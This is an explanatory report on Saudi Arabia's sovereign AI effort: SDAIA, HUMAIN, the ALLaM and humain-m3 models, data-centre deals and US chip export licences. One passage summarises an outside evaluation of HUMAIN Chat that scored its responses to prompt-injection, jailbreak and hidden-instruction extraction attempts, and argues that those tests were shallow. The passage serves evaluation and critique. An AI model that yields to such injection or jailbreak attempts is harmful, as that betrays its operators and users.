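# Saudi Arabia's sovereign AI programme: SDAIA, the ALLaM model and HUMAIN

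## Who runs Saudi AI, and what "sovereign" means

Saudi Arabia runs its national AI programme mainly through two organisations. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency founded in 2019, makes policy, enforces the data protection law and operates digital systems for the rest of the government. HUMAIN, a state-owned company launched in May 2025, builds data centres, develops AI models and sells access to both. The programme's best-known product, a language model for Arabic and English called ALLaM, began at SDAIA and now belongs to HUMAIN. Abdullah Alghamdi is president of SDAIA, Tareq Amin is chief executive of HUMAIN, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. The government has named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and officials and executives often call what they are building "sovereign" AI.

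### The meaning of sovereign AI

Strictly, sovereign AI is AI that a state can build, run and change without another state or a foreign company being able to cut it off. The term is often used more loosely. On 9 July 2026, during the Canadian prime minister's visit to the kingdom, HUMAIN and the Canadian company Cohere announced that they would develop "enterprise and sovereign AI models" together, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). A model that a Canadian firm helps to make could still meet the strict definition if the Saudi side ends up with a full copy, the right to alter it and machines to run it on. That depends on the terms of the contract, which can't be inferred from the word "sovereign".

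At its Riyadh offices in November 2026, HUMAIN said that it would own its entire "stack", meaning every layer from the data centre to the finished application, and that the stack would be "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom" (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*).

Claims of this kind run together three sorts of control that a state can hold separately:

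- Control of institutions and rules: who decides what developers may build, who may use which data, and who pays a penalty for breaking the rules.
- Control of models: whether the state has its own copy of a model and people who can retrain it.
- Control of computing and its finance: whether the state can get the chips, electricity and money that models need, and keep getting them if a supplier or a foreign government objects.

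Almost any functioning state can have the first, since it needs only laws and officials. The other two are harder, and explaining why requires defining a few terms.

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers using a vast quantity of text, and the resulting numbers are called weights. Developers often save effort through continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text, such as Arabic, instead of starting from random weights. A later stage, safety training, is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests.

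A model's weights are stored as a file. For the 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, that file is about 68 gigabytes at the common storage size of two bytes per parameter, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the weights and run them on their own machines, under a licence. After the download, the developer has no technical means of taking the model back, but it can decline to publish the next one, and a state that has only ever downloaded models may not be able to make a replacement.

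Whoever holds the file still needs hardware. Both training and inference at any scale require AI chips, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Alhamawi reported that HUMAIN plans to offer an open-weight model of 3 trillion parameters in Saudi Arabia from December 2026, which the company called the world's largest. At two bytes each, those parameters fill about 6 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip, so HUMAIN needs a cluster of chips just to run the model. American companies design the leading chips, and shipping advanced ones to Saudi Arabia requires an export licence, the US government's permission to send them to a given country or buyer. Engineers measure the size of the data centres that house the chips by electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts).

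### SDAIA

King Salman created SDAIA by royal decree on 30 August 2019. Decrees issued the same day set up two bodies linked to it: the National Center for Artificial Intelligence, where ALLaM began, and the National Data Management Office, which sets standards for how public bodies manage and protect their data. A third linked body, the National Information Center, already existed. SDAIA has about 3,000 employees and oversees two services that residents use constantly: Nafath, the single login for government websites, and Tawakkalna, a mobile app for official services and documents.

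Much of SDAIA's influence inside the government comes from this infrastructure. In Al-Madina's *رئيس «سدايا»: دمج 560 نظامًا حكوميًّا لدعم صناعة القرار* (2026), Alghamdi described how merging 560 government systems supports official decision-making. A ministry that wants to use another ministry's data will probably go through SDAIA.

SDAIA's strongest legal power is also over data. It enforces the Personal Data Protection Law, Saudi Arabia's first comprehensive privacy statute, which came into force on 14 September 2023 and became fully enforceable a year later. Any organisation that controls personal data must tell SDAIA of a breach within 72 hours of learning about it. SDAIA can fine violators up to 5 million riyals, about $1.3 million, and double the fine for a repeat offence. Disclosing sensitive data to cause harm carries up to two years in prison. SDAIA also issues guidance on AI ethics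 and safety, but this guidance carries no fines.

Alghamdi, a computer scientist and former academic, has led the authority since it was founded and was still its president when Al-Madina's report appeared on 25 November 2026. Much of his job is diplomatic. In July 2026, during a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, he met the director general of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and discussed partnerships on ethical policies for AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026).

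### HUMAIN

The Crown Prince launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN has four lines of business: data centres; computing infrastructure and cloud platforms, which customers rent; AI models, including ALLaM; and finished AI products for companies and government bodies. Wamda (2025) reported that the state transferred an older company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, to HUMAIN during 2025.

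Amin is a telecoms engineer and executive. He became known at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, where he ran a national phone network largely as software on ordinary servers instead of the specialised equipment that operators usually buy from a few vendors. He then moved to Saudi Arabia to head Aramco Digital, the state oil company's technology subsidiary, before joining HUMAIN. His background is in building and running infrastructure rather than AI research, which suits a company with two of its four business lines in data centres and cloud computing.

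He tends to describe sovereignty as a matter of place. "Everything that we’ve talked about is building that intelligence in Saudi Arabia," he said on 31 August 2026 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh (Arab News, *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships*, 2026). Place matters because Saudi courts and police can reach a building in Riyadh, and a foreign government cannot simply order it to close. But location is probably the easiest part of sovereignty to buy, and a data centre on Saudi soil may still be full of chips that only a foreign company can replace, running a model that only a foreign company knows how to improve.

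In October 2025 PIF and Aramco agreed in outline that Aramco would take a significant minority stake in HUMAIN. They announced the closing of the deal on 1 November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco now holds 49 per cent through a subsidiary and PIF keeps 51. Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026) reports that Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash for its share during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets.

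The Saudi state also controls Aramco, so no foreign shareholder can outvote it at HUMAIN. A share listing could bring in outside investors. HUMAIN has begun preparing for one, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no definite timetable or size for the offering. PIF could sell part of its holding in a listing and still keep control if it chose suitable terms.

### How ALLaM changed hands

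In its first years, SDAIA both made AI policy and developed AI. Its National Center for AI trained the early ALLaM models, while other parts of SDAIA wrote the rules on data. The launch of HUMAIN ended that arrangement. The new company took on Arabic language models as one of its four businesses, continued developing ALLaM and used it to power HUMAIN Chat, a free Arabic-first chat application. By August 2026, Amin was listing ALLaM as one of the models in a HUMAIN library open to developers. The shareholders' statement that Abdel Azim published in November 2026 also includes ALLaM among HUMAIN's advanced models, but it gives no terms for the transfer, such as a price or a right for SDAIA to keep using and altering the model.

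Those terms would matter if HUMAIN and the government wanted different things from ALLaM. An agency that is only a customer would need HUMAIN's agreement, unlike one that keeps a copy of the weights and a team able to retrain them. The difference is mostly theoretical while the state owns all of HUMAIN, but it would matter more if the company were listed on a stock exchange.

HUMAIN got the model, but SDAIA kept the data, along with the policy role, enforcement of the privacy law, the login and app that residents use, and the merged government systems. A developer improving an Arabic model for Saudi hospitals or courts would want that data as well as the model, so HUMAIN still needs SDAIA's cooperation.

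### The communications ministry

Besides SDAIA, which handles policy, and HUMAIN, which handles business, Saudi AI involves the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, under Abdullah Alswaha. The ministry signs agreements with HUMAIN, and Alswaha does much of the kingdom's technology diplomacy. He led the Saudi delegation to Geneva in July 2026, the month Alghamdi held his meetings there. Later that month he met ministers and the heads of investment and technology firms in South Korea to discuss AI, the digital economy and digital government services. Arab News' *Saudi tech minister discusses AI, investment partnerships in South Korea* (2026) noted that the governor of the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the telecoms regulator, went with him.

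SDAIA's remit also covers AI and digital government, so the responsibilities overlap. A foreign government that wants to talk to Saudi Arabia about AI can reasonably approach Alghamdi about ethics and data, Alswaha about investment and networks, or Amin about buying computing power. One person in Saudi Arabia can settle disputes over which office is responsible for what, which in many countries would last for years.

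### One chairman for the policymaker and the developer

Under the 2019 design, SDAIA, which makes AI policy, answered to the prime minister, King Salman, and the deputy prime minister, his son Mohammed bin Salman, chaired its board. In September 2022 the King made the Crown Prince prime minister. The Crown Prince remained chairman of SDAIA, so he now heads both its board and the office it answers to. He also chairs HUMAIN, the country's largest AI developer, and PIF, which owns 51 per cent of HUMAIN.

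This has practical advantages. Moving a flagship model from a government agency to a company would normally mean a long argument over staff, budgets and credit. HUMAIN was working on ALLaM within months of launching, had absorbed another state AI company by October 2025, and had the national oil company as a shareholder less than 18 months after it opened. Data centres need land, power connections, permits and capital at about the same time. The bodies that provide these do not naturally coordinate their schedules, but a chairman with authority over all of them can make them do so. Foreign partners also benefit, because another ministry is unlikely to block a promise from the top.

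Sharing a chairman with HUMAIN weakens SDAIA's oversight of the company. Suppose that HUMAIN Chat leaked its users' conversations. HUMAIN would have 72 hours to notify SDAIA, whose officials would then have to decide whether to investigate and whether to impose a fine. Their own chairman also chairs HUMAIN, launched it in person and has presented it as a national project. This could affect both the officials and HUMAIN's managers without anyone interfering, because they can work out for themselves what a finding against the company would mean. Supervision of the privacy law may later pass from SDAIA's direct control to the National Data Management Office, but that office is part of SDAIA, so the chairman would stay the same.

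The developer and the regulator were one organisation before 2025, but they now at least have separate chief executives and staff. A regulator that no longer builds the model has less reason to protect it. The Crown Prince may also want strict enforcement, because a scandal at HUMAIN would damage a project closely tied to his name. If he does, he can discipline the company faster than any regulator could.

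That sort of discipline depends on what the chairman wants and what his subordinates choose to tell him, and outsiders have little way to check either. Fines alone could hardly discipline HUMAIN, because the maximum for a single violation, 5 million riyals, is about one-twentieth of one per cent of the cash that Aramco is putting into the company this year. If SDAIA never penalised HUMAIN, an observer could not tell whether the company had behaved well or the authority had ignored its violations. European Union law tries to avoid that ambiguity by requiring data protection authorities to be independent of the governments that appoint them. Saudi Arabia fully controls its AI institutions in the sense that no foreign power can direct them, but the same concentration of authority leaves no one inside the system well placed to contradict the chairman.

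## The Arabic models: ALLaM and humain-m3

Saudi Arabia's Arabic models have drawn on foreign work from the beginning. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes the first four models from SDAIA's National Center for AI. Three of them, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, began as copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The team trained the fourth, which also has 7 billion parameters, from random weights.

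### How SDAIA trained the first models

The team could draw on about 4 trillion tokens of reasonably good English but only 270 billion tokens of original Arabic, from web pages, news, books, Wikipedia and audio transcripts. A model that starts from Llama 2 already has a lot of general knowledge, so it can use the Arabic mainly to learn the language.

The team first had to change the vocabulary. Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often split Arabic words into single letters, or even into the bytes that store each letter. An Arabic sentence therefore took up far more tokens than it needed to, which slowed training and inference and limited how much Arabic the model could take into account at once. The researchers trained a second tokenizer on Arabic and added its tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary.

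A model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The new Arabic tokens had no embeddings, so the team gave each one the average of the embeddings of the fragments into which the old tokenizer would have split it. For example, a word that the old tokenizer split into five letters started with the average of those letters' embeddings. This average is a poor guide to a word's meaning, but Bari and colleagues found that models learned much faster from it than from random numbers.

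The team then continued pretraining on a mixture of Arabic and English. It included English to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model could already do. After trying six ratios in short runs, the team chose 45 per cent Arabic and 55 per cent English. It trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on 1.2 trillion tokens of this mixture, and the 70-billion-parameter model on 600 billion. The smaller models still lost some English ability, while the largest improved in both languages.

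Half of the Arabic training data was machine-translated from English books, Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers. The translations doubled the Arabic data to 540 billion tokens, made training more stable and reduced forgetting. But training on so much translated English is slightly at odds with one of the project's aims, since the researchers worried that models built on English would erode regional identities.

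The last two stages turned text predictors into assistants. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from about 6 million examples of requests and good responses, in both languages. An earlier set had twice as many, but keeping only the better half made little difference to test scores. The resulting models were terse and "had limited guardrails", so the team added preference training, the closest that the 2024 recipe comes to safety training. The method, direct preference optimisation, takes a better and a worse response to each prompt and adjusts the weights to make the better one relatively more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. The team collected 25,854 such comparisons, on subjects that included religion, human rights and illegal activities, and people checked the better response in each. The model also generated extra bad responses, which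 brought the total to about 245,000 comparisons.

### The model that started from scratch

The fourth model trained on 4 trillion tokens of English and only then on the 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed text. SDAIA chose this order because small models that began with both languages sometimes learned both of them slowly. The design matched Llama 2's, which makes the two 7-billion models a natural pair to compare. After fine-tuning, they scored as follows on Arabic tests, in per cent:

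| Arabic test | Started from Llama 2 | Started from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions written in Arabic (ArabicMMLU) | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Exam questions translated from English (MMLU) | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Saudi national exams (ETEC) | 63.0 | 67.3 |
| School exams (Exams) | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| Mathematics (AraMath) | 36.5 | 42.2 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (AraSwag) | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Arab culture and values (ACVA) | 80.3 | 79.6 |
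| Avoiding common misconceptions (AraTruthfulQA) | 36.4 | 30.7 |

The model trained from scratch scored higher on six of the eight tests, most clearly in mathematics and the Saudi exams. It scored clearly lower on only one, the misconceptions test.

The model built from scratch was also trained on more text, 5.2 trillion tokens against 3.2 trillion for the Llama-based model, counting Meta's original training. The two also used different English text and different vocabularies. The extra text could account for the whole lead, so the comparison is weak evidence that starting from scratch makes a better model. It is much stronger evidence that by 2024 SDAIA had the people and machines to make a competitive small model without anyone else's weights.

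Doing the same at a larger size would have been hard. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations for 70 billion parameters and 5.2 trillion tokens. SDAIA's chips each performed around 150 trillion operations a second, so training would have taken about 4 million chip-hours, while the entire ALLaM project used about 5 million. The 70-billion-parameter model that started from Llama 2 was generally the strongest of the four. It scored 75.9 per cent on ArabicMMLU, compared with 40.8 per cent for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 at that size.

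### ALLaM 34B and HUMAIN Chat

HUMAIN launched HUMAIN Chat on 25 August 2025, first in Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN, 2025). The app ran on a new 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM and could search the web, understand speech in several Arabic dialects and switch between Arabic and English within a conversation. HUMAIN hosted it in the kingdom and did not offer the model's weights for download.

In the same announcement, HUMAIN said that its team of more than 120 specialists had built ALLaM 34B "from the ground up" and that the model "builds on" SDAIA's earlier models. Both can be true if HUMAIN reused SDAIA's data, methods and staff but started training from random weights. If it started from a foreign model's weights, "from the ground up" would be misleading on the point that matters most for sovereignty.

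HUMAIN did not say at the launch where the starting weights came from, and SDAIA's 2024 paper has no 34-billion-parameter model. The indirect evidence leans towards a start from scratch:

- Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* presented the model as an alternative to adapting foreign technology.
- Amin spoke of ALLaM in September 2026 as an attempt to create an Arabic model from scratch, in an interview with Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*. He added that it took about 4,000 GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip. SDAIA's team in 2024 never had more than 1,024, so he was probably thinking of a later model.
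- On the other side, Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, described the whole ALLaM family as using vocabulary expansion, a step that SDAIA needed only for the models it built on Llama 2. But Nacar's source for this was the 2024 paper, which cannot settle how HUMAIN made a later model.

A technical report like SDAIA's would resolve the matter and could also explain the training data. Arab News put the Arabic portion at more than 500 billion tokens and called it the largest Arabic dataset ever used. That is close to the 540 billion tokens SDAIA had assembled by 2024, half of which were translated from English. If HUMAIN used the same collection, the amount of original Arabic was much smaller than the reported figure.

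Nacar, a researcher in Riyadh with a group called the NAMAA Community, tested the product from the outside in 2025. He wrote 23 prompts and typed each into HUMAIN Chat five times, which produced 115 answers. Three AI models from other companies (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, safety and how well it followed instructions, and where relevant on its use of the right dialect. The average scores were:

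| Category | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Mixing Arabic and English | 4.92 |
| Writing letters, essays and other text | 4.92 |
| Factual knowledge | 4.77 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 4.74 |
| Reasoning | 4.64 |
| Safety | 4.54 |
| Regional dialects | 4.21 |
| Prompt injection (a request to ignore earlier instructions) | 4.20 |
| Jailbreaks (attempts to talk the model out of its rules) | 4.20 |
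| Data exfiltration (attempts to extract hidden instructions) | 4.20 |

The individual answers are more informative than the averages. When Nacar asked in the Najdi dialect of central Arabia about the weather in Riyadh, the app often replied with a weather summary in English. It often answered a casual Egyptian greeting with a formal self-introduction. These are weaknesses where an Arabic-first product should have an advantage. Nacar gave overall dialect scores of about 3.8 for Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian, 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine, all below the category average of 4.21. An average cannot be higher than all of its parts, so he must have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

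The safety scores show only that the app declined some simple improper requests. The 23 prompts were spread over ten categories, about two each. In one safety prompt, Nacar told the model to admit when it was unsure, then asked who was the first human to live in the future. The model correctly said that it did not know, but this is little evidence of whether it would help somebody make a weapon. The prompt injection example was a request for a random secret password, which any password manager can generate. Repeating a prompt five times tests whether the app is consistent, but not how it would respond to an attacker who tries a hundred different wordings. Because Nacar could reach the model only through the chat page, he could not tell whether a refusal came from ALLaM or from a separate filter that HUMAIN might have placed in front of it.

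### humain-m3

At LEAP on 3 September 2026, a year after launching ALLaM 34B, HUMAIN (2026) announced humain-m3, an Arabic model "developed by MiniMax". MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2022 and listed in Hong Kong. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) noted that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships.

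MiniMax built humain-m3 from its own open-weight model, M3, which it had launched on 1 June, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. It continued pretraining the model on Arabic, broadly as SDAIA had done with Llama 2. HUMAIN said in a release carried by GDN Online that the extra training used more than one trillion tokens of "Arabic-native content". That is nearly four times the amount of original Arabic in SDAIA's 2024 collection.

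humain-m3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 428 billion parameters. It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. Only about 23 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs less calculation per token than a conventional 34-billion-parameter model. It still needs memory for all 428 billion, about 856 gigabytes at two bytes each.

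HUMAIN published results from seven public Arabic tests, and humain-m3 came first in five. 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports averages of 89.37 per cent for humain-m3, 87.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. humain-m3 beat the base M3 by 9.03 points, which puts the base at about 80.3. If these are percentages of correct answers, the Arabic training removed nearly half of M3's errors, a substantial gain for three months' work.

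The lead of about two points over the American models is less certain. HUMAIN chose the tests and published the results itself, and questions from public tests can appear in a trillion tokens of training text. The comparison is also dated, since Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has released its GPT-6.2 models.

humain-m3 was not the first Arabic language model, although Dou, in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*, called it the first designed specifically for the language. ALLaM is older, and so is Jais, a model that SDAIA's researchers used for comparison in 2024. What was new for HUMAIN was paying another company to do the training.

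The September version was a preview on HUMAIN Node, the company's developer platform, and its safety training was unfinished. HUMAIN planned to release the weights in October under the MiniMax Community License, but it is unclear whether it has done so. As MiniMax applies the licence to the base M3, anyone may use and modify the model for free for non-commercial purposes. Commercial users must display the words "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax. If their products bring in more than $20 million a year, they must first get MiniMax's written permission. Nobody may use M3, or any model derived from it, for military purposes.

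If humain-m3 comes with the same terms, a Saudi ministry could run it freely for most civilian work. A large Saudi bank would have to write to the licensor in Shanghai to sell a service based on it, and the Saudi armed forces could not use it at all without breaking the licence. HUMAIN may have negotiated better terms for itself, since it commissioned the model. These limits are only legal, so a government could ignore them, but it would probably lose access to the next model.

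### What open weights secure

Amin admits that HUMAIN cannot yet build a leading model alone. He told Martin that the company lacks both the researchers and the computing power, comparing ALLaM's 4,000 GPUs with the hundreds of thousands at OpenAI. "So short term, my open-weight models are the strategy to guarantee sovereignty," he said. When HUMAIN installed two of OpenAI's open-weight models in Saudi Arabia, he also said in Zawya's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's latest open source models on Groq platform* that hosting them locally would give Saudi developers frontier AI "with full sovereignty".

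An episode in 2026 supports part of this argument. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and within days a US export control directive interrupted foreign access. Worldwide service returned in July, after less than three weeks, according to 华尔街见闻. Customers of a model like Fable 5 send every request to computers that the developer controls, so the developer or its government can cut them off overnight. A Saudi company that had built its product around Fable 5 would have had to stop or switch to another model, while a Riyadh hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected.

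Many governments have come to the same view. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to 华尔街见闻. The number of projects that train an open-weight model further on local data had more than doubled since the end of 2024.

Having the weights locally doesn't give HUMAIN the next model, though, and a model can fall behind within months. HUMAIN could keep its copy of humain-m3 up to date on Saudi law or regional slang by training it on newer Arabic text. Matching a new generation's reasoning or programming ability would be much harder, because those abilities come largely from the base model, which MiniMax makes. MiniMax could keep its next model closed or tighten the licence, and the Chinese government could restrict exports. HUMAIN would still have humain-m3, but its customers might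 prefer something newer.

Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, took a more generous view in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen told Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, that MiniMax provides the core technology and initial weights and that the Saudi side gets infrastructure it can control and upgrade. Control is plausible if HUMAIN holds the weights. HUMAIN's ability to upgrade them depends on who does the work, and MiniMax did it for the first version.

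Amin's answer is to make HUMAIN a marketplace, "a Switzerland for open models", that offers models from competing countries. Besides MiniMax, he has announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer. Having many suppliers reduces the risk, because a Chinese export ban would leave the French and American models in place, and an American ban would leave the others. It wouldn't help if the best developers everywhere stopped publishing their weights, and a neutral marketplace has little influence over that decision.

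His partnership with Reflection AI, an American company, comes closer to addressing the underlying problem. According to Amin, Reflection is teaching HUMAIN's staff how to tune and improve ALLaM until it becomes a frontier model. If that works, the kingdom would gain people who can build the next version, which it can't get by downloading a model. Amin also said that Reflection gives HUMAIN "the sovereignty that we need", an odd claim to make about a company subject to American law. How much sovereignty HUMAIN gains will depend on how much of the training its own staff learn to do, and on whether they will be allowed to continue without Reflection if the partnership ends.

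Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN building national AI orchestration platform* listed four models running, or due to run, on "national sovereign infrastructure". "Sovereign" describes the infrastructure better than the models, since only ALLaM is Saudi. The others are DeepSeek, a Chinese model in Aramco Digital's data centres; Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI; and a model from Canada's Cohere, whose deployment is planned.

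In the plan that Alhamawi reported, HUMAIN promised a 3-trillion-parameter model for December 2026. It would be about seven times the size of humain-m3 and nearly 90 times the size of ALLaM 34B. It is unclear who made the model, but HUMAIN probably did not train it alone. Only two months earlier, Amin had said that he didn't think anybody in the Middle East could yet claim to have built a state-of-the-art frontier model.

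## Chips, data centres and money

HUMAIN wants to make Saudi Arabia the world's largest exporter of AI tokens. Customers abroad would send requests to AI models running on chips in Saudi Arabia and pay for the answers by the token. The kingdom would in effect be exporting electricity. "AI is an energy game," Amin said in February 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world’s largest AI token exporter* (2026). Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* that Saudi planners think cheap power and quick permits would let them serve AI for 30 per cent less than it costs in the United States. According to Kahn, HUMAIN aims to have 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2034, behind only the US and China.

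HUMAIN aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin is building HUMAIN*. More recently, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) put the 2030 target at 3 gigawatts. HUMAIN may have raised its target or may be counting capacity differently.

Amin told Martin about two ways to make money from this capacity. One is to build data centres to order for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, which buy their own chips. As landlord, HUMAIN then supplies the building, power and cooling but has little say over what the computers do. The other is for HUMAIN to run AI models itself and sell the inference. That could earn more per megawatt, but HUMAIN has to obtain chips and find customers for their output. Only the second option puts much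 computing under a Saudi company's control.

### What exists so far

Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures reported in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). That total covers all owners and uses, including ordinary web hosting. HUMAIN's lower target for 2030 is about four times as much.

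HUMAIN started building its first data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, in 2025 and expected to launch them in the second quarter of 2026. It is unclear how much of either site is now running. The company said in September that the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February, had not disrupted its timetable.

Other sites are at an earlier stage. HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October HUMAIN invited bids to build another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, with an option to double it. It has also picked a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026), but the terms bring the contractor in early, usually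 before the design is finished.

If HUMAIN is starting from close to nothing, it would have to open about 475 megawatts of data-centre capacity a year for four years to reach 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Each year's addition would roughly equal Saudi Arabia's entire present capacity.

### The deals

By the end of November 2025 HUMAIN had announced large computing deals with five American companies. Kahn's article and a HUMAIN press release, which TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) carried, give these terms:

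| Partner | Announced | Size | Who owns the chips | Who uses them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2025, enlarged in November 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips over three years | HUMAIN or its customers | HUMAIN and its customers | Plan; small part licensed |
| AMD | 2025 | $10 billion, 500 megawatts over five years | Unclear | Unclear | Signed |
| Qualcomm | October 2025 | 200 megawatts, starting in 2026 | Probably HUMAIN | Probably HUMAIN, for inference | Signed |
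| Amazon | November 2025 | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh | Probably Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | Announced |
| xAI | November 2025 | Data centre of 500 megawatts or more | Unclear | xAI, for its Grok models | Signed |

Neither HUMAIN nor its partners appear to have confirmed a large delivery under any of them.

The deals overlap, so their sizes can't simply be added up. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that HUMAIN would start with 18,000 of its GB300 Blackwell chips. In November HUMAIN said it would launch those same chips with xAI, in the first cluster of xAI's Saudi network. So xAI will now use, at least partly, the chips that were meant to start HUMAIN's own programme. Its plans for the network include training future versions of Grok.

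The 600,000 total also includes chips at sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Chips in Texas might earn HUMAIN money, but they would not add to the computing power in Saudi Arabia, and an American court could order HUMAIN to switch them off.

The most recent Nvidia plan is more modest and more specific. In October 2026 HUMAIN announced 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) sets out the phases:

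- 14 megawatts of Blackwell chips, about 6,000 of them, starting in the last quarter of 2026.
- 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, about 21,000 chips, in mid-2027. An unnamed American customer would get 50 megawatts of this and HUMAIN's own cloud 20.

The Vera Rubin phase still depends on final agreements. HUMAIN did not say whether the 84 megawatts count towards the earlier totals.

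Under its deal, Amazon will "deploy and manage" the chips in a dedicated zone in Riyadh. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip that HUMAIN's Blackwell phase implies, 150,000 chips would draw about 350 megawatts, three-quarters of the country's data-centre capacity in early 2026. Amazon is also building a Saudi region of its general cloud service for $5.3 billion. ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected opening date. Saudi customers of either service will have their data and computing nearby, run by a company subject to American law.

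HUMAIN also invested $3 billion in xAI before Elon Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, and took SpaceX public. Martin called the investment an early win. HUMAIN now both leases data-centre capacity to xAI and owns part of its parent company, so a bad year for Musk's AI business could reduce both HUMAIN's rental income and the value of its shares. The holding is surely too small to give HUMAIN control over SpaceX.

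Buying from AMD and Qualcomm makes HUMAIN less dependent on Nvidia, but it doesn't reduce dependence on Washington, because both suppliers are American. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) describes a ready-made system that AMD and HUMAIN sell together to Saudi companies that don't want to rent space in a giant data centre.

### The export licence

US regulations require a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain groups of countries, and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another place under an American arms embargo. Saudi Arabia is in one of these groups, D:4, which concerns missile technology. D:4 countries are normally exempt from the chip requirement if they are also in A:5, a group of close American partners, but Saudi Arabia is not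 in A:5.

On 19 November 2025, during the Crown Prince's visit to Washington, the US Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. It gave the same allowance to G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring, but it did not publish the requirements. The licence covered about 6 per cent of the 600,000 chips in the plan HUMAIN had announced earlier that day.

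At 2.3 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 80 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the lower target for 2030. The 18,000 chips in the first cluster and the 27,000 in the October plan already appear to exceed that allowance, at 45,000 in total. The Vera Rubin chips are also more powerful than GB300s, so each should count as more than one GB300. HUMAIN will need another licence to carry out even these plans, unless the Commerce Department has granted one without announcing it or HUMAIN's customers bring their own.

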